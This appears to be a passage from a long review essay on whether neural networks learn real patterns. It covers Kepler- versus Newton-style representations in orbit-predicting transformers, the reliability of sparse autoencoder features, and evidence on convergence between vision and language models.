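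The test gives one score for treating the same state alike and another for telling different states apart. On both, 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. With five pads, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM trained on the same data scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the network's design made a large difference. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score.

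However, learning to predict moves did help when Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to judge which colour had more discs. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. The random labels may explain the contrast. Two boards that differ by one disc receive unrelated labels, so a network that treats similar boards alike gets a lower second score, even though treating them alike helps with many ordinary questions about a board.

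The transformer was also worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same moves, with a score of 0.46 compared with 0.63 for other pairs. We would expect this, because its training rewards it for distinguishing boards only when the difference helps to predict moves.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are weighted sums of these numbers. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. This is good evidence that it doesn't generalize in terms of Newton's variables. But it could contain much of the same information in another form, such as the star's mass, the shape and orientation of the ellipse, and the planet's place on it. These also determine the planet's position and velocity, but not through a weighted sum.

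### From bins to ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Before training, each bin has its own random list of 768 numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network Vafa and colleagues trained, the best linear readout of position from these lists accounted for 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86).

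An R² of 0.86 still leaves large errors. Positions spread evenly over 100 AU have a standard deviation of about 29 AU, so the typical error would be √0.14 × 29, or about 11 AU, more than twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. It would be hard for a network to calculate a force from distances that inaccurate. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store positions in a nonlinear form. The accuracy of its orbits suggests that its later layers recover the positions much better.

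They tested the effect of bins on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. The unexplained variation, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to *V*¹·³³/*D*¹·¹⁵, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. With twice as many bins, it would therefore take about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse. Liu and colleagues explain that each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this by forcing every prediction onto a fixed set of positions. Instead of using bins, they added random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. With the best amount of noise,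 ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

This still did not produce a Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the network's activity encoded the force and the shape and orientation of the ellipse. They varied the context, the number of earlier positions available for each prediction. The table gives the R² of the probes.

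| Positions in the context | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long context is called Keplerian, and the one with the short context is called Newtonian. Intermediate context lengths gave a gradual transition between the two.

### Why two positions lead to forces

Newton's equation of motion is second-order, meaning that the force determines how the velocity changes. Velocity is itself a change in position, so two successive positions give enough information to predict the third if the force is known. For a short time step Δ*t*, and with **r** as the planet's position relative to the star,

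**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + Δ*t*² **a**(*t*),

where **a** = −*GM* **r**/|**r**|³ is the acceleration due to a star of mass *M*, and *G* is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, a case that Liu, in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, studies separately. The last term bends the path towards the star.

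Liu and colleagues set *GM* = 1 for every orbit and used a time step of Δ*t* = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). If it moved in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Adding the force term, (−0.040, 0), gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to about 0.0001. A network with a context of two positions can compute the straight-line part with simple arithmetic, so most of what it has left to learn is the force. It could also work out the ellipse, because two positions a known time apart determine it when *GM* is known, but that calculation is much more roundabout.

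With 100 positions, the ellipse has an advantage because all the positions on an orbit lie on it, so a network can average out errors by fitting an ellipse to them. The noise that gave the best predictions had a standard deviation of 0.1, more than twice the force term in the example. A network can learn little about the force from two positions with that much noise. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, and they attribute this to the Keplerian method's greater resistance to noise.

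The bins used by Vafa and colleagues should have a similar effect. The force term for the Earth over one week is about 0.0145 AU, or roughly one bin. For a planet at Jupiter's distance, it is 27 times smaller. A few weekly positions in a row therefore contain almost no information about the force on most of the simulated planets, so the network has to use a longer stretch of the orbit. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu (2026) claims that transformers learn Kepler's laws. This is plausible for Vafa and colleagues' network, but the direct evidence for ellipses comes from the networks that Liu and colleagues trained.

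The evidence for forces also has a gap. Rearranging the equation gives

**a**(*t*) ≈ [**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) − 2**r**(*t*) + **r**(*t* − Δ*t*)] / Δ*t*².

If the network's activity contains the two input positions and the predicted one, a linear probe could therefore obtain the force from them, even if the network never calculated a force to make its prediction. As with the belief states in the coin example, a successful probe may only be recovering the prediction. Liu and colleagues used only probes. A better test would change the supposed force in the network's activity and check whether the predicted position moved by Δ*t*² times the change.

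### Two real patterns

Listing an orbit of 100 positions takes 200 numbers. When *GM* is known, Kepler's description needs only four: the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's starting place on it. Newton's also needs four, two for the starting position and two for the starting velocity. The rules for turning these numbers into an orbit are short in both cases. By Dennett's test both patterns are real, and compression gives little reason to prefer either for these data.

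The difference appears when the data include other kinds of problem. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes the model in a two-part code as the part that holds reusable structure, and Newton's law can be reused in many more situations than Kepler's ellipses. If a second star enters the system, for example, Newton's description only needs to add the star's mass, position and velocity, because the two forces add together. The path is no longer an ellipse, so Kepler's description loses most of its compression. Newton's law therefore gives a shorter description of a sufficiently varied collection of motions, and it captures more modal structure on the scale that Ladyman and Nefdt propose. A network trained only on planets around single stars doesn't benefit from this.

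Even orbits around a single star can reveal the force law if they are varied enough. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) shows that gravity and a spring-like force that grows with distance fit a single circular orbit equally well. Elongated orbits, or orbits of different sizes around the same star, can distinguish the two forces. In *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026), a method that searches for formulas found an inverse-square law in the orbits of 308 asteroids. On 31 asteroids left out of the search, this law predicted accelerations almost as well as a law refitted to each orbit.

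Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would generalize to situations very different from its training data, but they did not test this. Their orbits stayed between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the star. A network could approximate the force well over that range with a patchwork of the kind Freeborn describes, and it would score just as high on the probe. It might fail outside that range or with two stars.

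### Whether a short context gives away the answer

Limiting the context to two positions builds in the assumption that a planet's future depends only on its current position and velocity. It doesn't specify that the force points towards the star or weakens with the square of the distance. The same limit would suit a spring force or any other force that depends only on position. Specifying one context length out of 100 also takes fewer than seven bits.

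Other researchers have built much more prior knowledge into their systems. Vafa and colleagues mention that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 by building Newton's laws of motion into a network. Freeborn built a system that models the orbit of Mars by assuming an ellipse and Kepler's rule that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He acknowledges that its success depends on assumptions that arguably contain some of Kepler's insight. By comparison, the short context mainly makes curve-fitting less useful, and the network still has to learn the force from the data.

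But the researchers' knowledge of physics helped in two other ways. Two positions are enough only because every orbit had the same value of *GM*. Vafa and colleagues simulated systems in which the star's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least a third position to estimate the star's pull. The researchers also had to know that they wanted a network that used a force. The long context gave better predictions, so an engineer choosing by prediction error would have kept the network that used ellipses.

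### Forces in the original network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues were trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and applied a linear probe to one of its later layers. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's force predictions had a 0.91 correlation with the true values. The correlation was 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions.

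Fine-tuning changed the later layers and weakened their representation of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data. Every star had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error by relying on constants and discarding quantities it had previously used.

This is strong evidence that the original network contained more information about forces than its fine-tuned predictions suggested, but weaker evidence that it had learned Newton's law. The probe's average error was still about 25%, and the formula fitted to its output included an unexplained term as well as 1/*r*². A Keplerian network would also need to represent the planet's distance from the star, which largely determines the force. The result is similar to the R² of about 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for force with long contexts.

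Unlike probing, fine-tuning shows how the network generalizes from a few new examples. Fine-tuning the original network on a few measured forces would still give poor predictions, even if a probe could extract better ones.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but, in one version, also trained the network to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant during an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the mean squared error of its predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. When the networks with and without this extra training also received velocities and masses, the extra training still reduced the average error, from 0.23 to 0.14, but it helped in only three of the five runs. Angular momentum stays constant under any force directed at the star, so training on it does not reveal the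 inverse-square law.

Another version of the network used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own internal activity for each body would change over time. After fine-tuning on 25 forces per orbit, the cosine of the angle between its predicted forces and the true ones averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary network. Perfect agreement would give 1. This comparison used only one training run per network.

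The most accurate network calculated how the bodies moved relative to each other. Its mean squared error was 0.06 square AU, compared with 0.20 for a similar network without this calculation. However, its predicted orbits were less physically realistic in that they conserved angular momentum less well.

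## Whether interpretable features belong to the network or to the method

In the orbit experiments, researchers knew which quantities to look for because physicists had already described planetary motion using forces and ellipses. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. The most common way to search for features without such a list is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first network's internal activity as the sum of a few standard parts. Researchers then label each part by examining the inputs that activate it. But some of the parts might come from the autoencoder rather than the first network.

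The label researchers give a feature can also imply more than the evidence supports. Suppose they use an autoencoder to extract a feature from an X-ray network's activity and label it "pneumonia". They could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test: that the feature is a real pattern in the activity, that the network uses it in diagnosis, or that it tracks pneumonia in patients.

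| Claim | Test that bears on it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The part is a real pattern in the activity | It shortens the description of new activity more than a random part does | The network may ignore it |
| The network uses it | Changing it alters the diagnosis as the label predicts, and an equal change in a random direction does not | It may respond to the mark left by a portable X-ray machine |
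| It tracks something in the target | It agrees with independent evidence about patients, including those at other hospitals | The network may ignore it, or it may track something that usually accompanies pneumonia |

The word "feature" makes these claims easy to confuse. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for a component inside a model and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component a vehicle and the property its content.

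### Rebuilding activity from a dictionary

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. With two units, for example, three features could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the activity is (−1, 1.74), the feature with direction (−0.5, 0.87) has the value 2 and the others are inactive. This only works when few features are active at once, because if all three had the value 2, they would cancel out.

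A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from many examples of a network's activity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For activity **x**, the autoencoder computes

**z** = *f*(*E* **x** + **e**) and **x̂** = *D* **z** + **d**,

where **x̂** is its reconstruction of **x**. Each column of *D* is an entry in a dictionary of directions, and *z*ⱼ is the amount of entry *j* in the reconstruction. The function *f*, such as a ReLU, sets most of these amounts to zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, **e** and **d** to minimize the average of

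‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the autoencoder for using many entries. If a single entry of length one should contribute an amount *a*, the loss is lowest at *z* = *a* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the autoencoder records a contribution of 2 as 1.8 and leaves out anything below 0.2. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest amounts.

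The result is a compressed description of the network's activity, so Dennett's test applies to it. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google whose activity at each token consists of 2,304 numbers. The dictionary had 73,728 entries, of which about 160 were active per token in the main comparison. At eight bits per number, the raw activity takes 18,432 bits per token. Identifying the 160 active entries takes about 1,640 bits and recording their amounts takes 1,280, for a total of about 2,920. Storing the dictionary at the same precision adds about 2.7 bits per token when spread over the 500 million tokens of training data.

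However, one design's reconstruction left 15% of the variation unexplained at this setting. An ideal code for 2,304 independent random numbers would need only about 3,150 bits to reach the same accuracy, so a short list of entries isn't strong evidence that the autoencoder has found structure.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover known directions. They generated artificial activity, with 100 numbers per sample, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained 71% of the variation. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them the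 most common ones. A real network may arrange its features in a way that makes them easier to recover than random directions, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

If autoencoders gave equally sensible labels for a network with random weights, the labels would be weak evidence of what training had taught a network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random parameters. For each autoencoder, they had a language model label 100 entries, then checked whether each label predicted which words activated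 its entry. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially for the larger models.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained network new random numbers each time a word occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the other labels come from regularity in the input. A word normally enters a network as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers preserve much of that regularity. In random versions of the largest model, for example, entries responded to "trainers", "papers" and "Stark". These entries are real patterns in the activity and track something in the text. But the random networks are very bad at predicting the next word, so they don't use the entries for prediction.

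Training does add something. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, and it rose in the later layers of trained networks but not in those of random ones. Only trained networks had entries that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Futrell and Mahowald cite grammatical representations that generalize across languages, which responses to particular words could not explain. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

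Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed either the dictionary's directions or the weights that determine when each entry is active at random values, or let the directions change only slightly from random starting points. The table compares trained autoencoders with the partly random ones on four standard tests, each with a maximum score of 1.

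| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the autoencoders that gave close results for reconstruction and editing could still learn a good deal. Their directions could move until their cosine similarity with their starting points fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas the best match among 73,728 completely random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. With fully fixed directions, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

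Scores that high for fixed random directions still show how little the tests require. Accidental matches are more likely in a large dictionary. Suppose ten of twenty test sentences are about sport, and each of 73,728 entries is active on ten of the twenty, chosen at random. The chance that at least one entry is active on exactly the ten sport sentences is about one in three. Testing that entry on new sentences would show that the match was accidental. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

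### One network, many dictionaries

Another way to separate the network's contribution from the method's is to train several autoencoders on the same network, changing only their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two such autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 entries, shared only 30% of them. The figure was 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 entries trained on a small Pythia model. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched entries had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

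How much the dictionaries agree depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older ReLU design. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a consistency score of 0.80 for suitably chosen TopK autoencoders, although this is an average correlation between dictionaries, not the percentage of entries they share.

The entries that fail to reappear also seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry from one run had a match in about 75% of the others. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Labels for this unstable group more often described fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of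 labels for the stable group.

Gerasimov and colleagues then replaced GPT-2's activity with reconstructions that left out some of the entries. They removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the unstable entries still raised the prediction loss only modestly, while removing the stable ones raised it much more. This is good evidence that the network needs the information in the stable entries, but not that each entry's label correctly describes what the network uses that information for.

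As a group, the unstable entries occupied much the same region of the activity in every run, so they aren't simply noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen when a concept varies continuously. One autoencoder might divide temperature into 0–10, 10–20 and 20–30 degrees, and another into 5–15, 15–25 and 25–35. The entries don't match, but both dictionaries describe the same scale. The scale would then belong to the network, even though the method produced the divisions.

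An entry that reappears in every run could still be a product of the method, because all the runs use the same design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design suits concepts arranged in a particular way. An entry in a ReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

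They tested this on artificial clusters of points, where each cluster stood for a concept. They scored entries by F1, which combines the share of a concept's examples that activate an entry with the share of the entry's activations that belong to the concept. The ReLU design scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that lay between other clusters. For example, an entry scores 0.5 if it responds to every point in its cluster but two-thirds of its activations come from points outside it.

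TopK has a different limitation, because it uses the same number of entries for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 independent ways. TopK described a cluster well only when the number of active entries was greater than the number of independent ways the cluster varied.

The researchers built an autoencoder called SpaDE to show that these assumptions caused the failures. SpaDE measures distances from typical examples and can vary the number of active entries. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On the activity of an image model, some of its entries perfectly identified a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps. But SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into too many special cases. The tools for studying a network therefore have inductive biases, as the network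 itself does.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. Williams and colleagues question whether a single correct division exists. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the true one, and different divisions of a network may similarly suit different purposes. This fits Dennett's view that Jones and Brown can both be right about the bar code. Some divisions will still be better than others, because they describe the activity in fewer bits or better predict the effects of an intervention.

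### Changing a feature

Interventions provide the best evidence that a network uses a feature. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised its activation far above the normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can cause behavior that fits its label, but the change was too extreme to show what the feature normally does.

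The editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used is more demanding. It measures whether a change affects one fact and leaves others alone. Researchers take the activity for "Paris", replace selected entries with their values for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French. However, training selects which entries to replace, so a high score can reflect a good selection from a large dictionary. The score is evidence about a group of entries, and the score of about 0.6 for fixed random directions is a better baseline than zero.

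Single entries often make poor controls for concepts with a curved arrangement. If the days of the week lie around a circle of radius 1, adding the Thursday direction to activity for Wednesday gives a point in a direction halfway between the two days but 1.8 units from the centre, where the network may never have produced activity. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved gradually from the average activity for one value of a concept to the average for another, and the probabilities of related outputs, such as the names of days, changed smoothly. They found the averages from examples they had already sorted by value, not from an autoencoder, so the result is good evidence that the network itself uses the arrangement.

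*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. The lens searches for concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how the model's activity affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts (Bownds 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available for report and reasoning.

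An autoencoder selects directions that help to reconstruct activity, whether or not they affect the output. The Jacobian lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so its results are more direct evidence of what the network uses. But the lens averages over many contexts, so its results may not describe any particular one, and it will presumably miss features that have no obvious name. The model may also be disposed to say something false, since it can learn common false beliefs from its training text.

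### Features checked against biology and chess

To tell whether a feature tracks the target, researchers need evidence about the target that doesn't come from the network. Such evidence exists for protein models, which train on amino acid sequences, because biologists have separately recorded what many parts of proteins do. Hindupur and colleagues cite three studies in which autoencoder entries from protein models correlate with binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and with functional motifs, short recurring stretches linked to a protein's function.

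These matches are better evidence about the target than a label written by a language model, since binding is something proteins physically do. But they are not fully independent evidence, because biologists infer many database annotations by comparing a protein's sequence with those of known relatives. An entry could match such annotations by responding to a family of related sequences rather than to what makes the protein bind. A stricter test would use annotations based on laboratory measurements, in families left out of the search for matching entries.

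Researchers can also compare results from models of the genome and its regulation with biology. Bhalla and colleagues mention hierarchical representations in genomics and cite a 2026 study that used autoencoders to identify candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetics, the chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a biological condition. A candidate found inside a network could still be only a pattern in the dataset, so measurements on new samples would have to confirm it before it counted as a biological discovery.

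A laboratory could go further by intervening on the protein itself, as Buckner suggested for protein folding. If an entry for binding sites is active on a stretch with no known function, chemists could alter the amino acids there and check whether this stops the protein from binding to its partner, while equal changes elsewhere have little effect. That result would confirm that the entry tracks binding in this protein, but not that the model uses the entry in its predictions.

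Chess allows another kind of check because its rules completely define the target. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up habits from human games. Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that seemed absent from human play and kept those they could teach to another network. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, the grandmasters did better on new positions involving the same concepts.

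This is encouraging evidence that a network can contain useful patterns that experts had not noticed but can learn. Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from the effects of practice or differences in difficulty between the positions. The study also counted AlphaZero's choices as the correct answers, so a higher score shows closer agreement with AlphaZero, not necessarily better chess. AlphaZero is strong enough that its choices are a good guide, but a more direct test would be whether players who learned a concept won more games from positions where it applied.

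## Whether different networks arrive at the same patterns

Another way to check whether a network's patterns are real is to see whether other networks find them too. If two networks have different designs and are trained on different data about the same target, but still learn the same structure, the target is the most likely common cause. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, predicts that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them.

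When different networks learn the same pattern, this is evidence that the pattern is real only to the extent that the networks are independent. Matching accounts of an accident from two witnesses are good evidence of what happened, unless both witnesses read about it in the same newspaper. Networks can likewise learn the same pattern because their datasets have the same quirks or because their designs share an inductive bias.

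### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the early work on similarity between networks dealt only with vision (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extended it to language in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as networks grow larger and more capable, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute for each input) converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective and whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows.

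A vision model and a language model may use lists of different lengths, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network places close together. They find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common. In the invented example below, *k* is 1 and each network places five items along a line.

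| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | Cat | Cat |
| Horse | 3 | 5 | Dog | Car |
| Car | 10 | 7 | Bus | Horse |
| Bus | 12 | 13 | Car | Car |

The networks agree on three of five items, so they score 0.6. With *n* items, unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here.

Among 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks also agreed more with each other. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, with *k* = 10. The better a language model predicted text, the better its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, which means 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with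 about 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks share a bias towards simple solutions, which steers them towards the same ones.

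They also prove convergence for an idealized world, in which every photograph or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. The proof concerns contrastive networks, which learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the best such network, the similarity of observations *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant and the choice of units,

log₂ [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))].

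The similarity between *a* and *b* is the number of bits that knowing *b* saves when encoding *a*. Suppose *a* and *b* each occur 1% of the time, and half the occurrences of *b* come with *a*. Encoding *a* takes 6.64 bits without *b* and one bit with it, so the similarity is 5.64. Because photographs and sentences correspond to the same events, they have the same co-occurrence statistics, and networks trained on either arrive at the same similarities.

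Real captions don't match pictures one to one. The proof also supports a weaker conclusion about the world than the hypothesis does, because its statistics are those of the events people record. If people both photograph and write about weddings more than funerals, networks trained on either kind of data will share that bias. Huh and colleagues also allow an "event" to be just an index for observations, with no physical meaning, in which case the networks need not converge on a target at all.

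*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but finds the Platonic reading unclear, because a probability distribution over events is not a representation that networks could converge to. The similarities in the formula are at least a definite candidate for what networks converge to. As a test, Huh and colleagues derived layouts of colours from two sources, language models and counts of how often colours occur together in photographs. Both roughly matched the layout that people perceive. This is encouraging, but cameras record colour in a way that suits human eyes, so the photographs were not fully independent of human perception.

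### Hard tasks and few solutions

The argument about many tasks is a version of the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins put forward in 2024. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two of them are likely to be. For example, a network that only has to identify which of two towns is farther north can use a list of latitudes. If it also has to give the distance between any two of 100 towns, a map is one of the few compact methods that work.

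The more answers a task fixes, the fewer rules for turning inputs into outputs will fit it. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible combinations, so there are 256 possible rules for giving each combination a yes or no answer. Each answer the task fixes halves that number, so fixing five answers leaves eight rules and fixing all eight leaves one. But a network could still carry out that one rule in many ways, so a hard task doesn't by itself make networks alike inside.

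*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the original principle as informal and proves a precise version for minimal solutions, roughly those with no unnecessary parts. Nayebi had already shown that two minimal systems that master the same tasks must have an invertible mapping between them. This is a weak kind of similarity, because an invertible mapping can be extremely complicated. The new theorems show that the mapping is linear for networks that use ReLUs or a smooth variant of the ReLU.

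This is a strong result where it applies, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find minimal networks, as the experiments on counting and brackets showed. The principle also doesn't separate the target from the dataset, since predicting web text well includes predicting the habits of the people who write it.

### Neighbours, distances and chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the reported convergence is an artefact of network size. Many studies use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, not just neighbours. The CKA expected by chance rises with the width of the networks. Two unrelated networks whose activity varies evenly in 200 directions would have an average CKA of 200/1,023, or about 0.2, on 1,024 items, according to a formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi,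 Han and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They set the zero point at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement.

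Shi and colleagues think the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA. The zero point depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and that level can grow faster with model size than the score does. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign. It therefore remains open whether networks converge in their overall arrangement.

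*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 204 pairs with a measure that spans the whole collection. For each network, the measure joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links two networks share. In the five-item example, both networks give the chain cat–dog–horse–car–bus, so they score 1 on this measure but 0.6 on neighbour overlap. On real models, the corrected score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968.

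However, such a set of links always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the shared links. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with size. The new measure therefore adds little evidence that networks agree on more than nearest neighbours.

You and colleagues also gave less credit for shared links whose relative lengths differed. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of a link's credit, the networks kept 39% of their neighbour score and 35% of their score for the whole collection. The improvement with model size also faded as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative than the lower scores because any such requirement lowers them.

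A difference in training objectives could produce this result. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive objectives in a simplified world with limited variety. With enough data, both learners put all distances in the same order, which is set by the data, but the sizes of the distances depend on the objective. Where one learns a squared distance *D*, the other learns 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)), where *t* is a constant. If *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73.

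### What happens with more pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour in both networks because there are few cars to choose from. With millions of pictures, its nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in a vision model, and a caption about the same make in a language model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that with *k* = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall is inevitable, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test finer. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Networks can therefore agree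 on fine distinctions, and these networks agreed much more when they had learned from the same kind of data.

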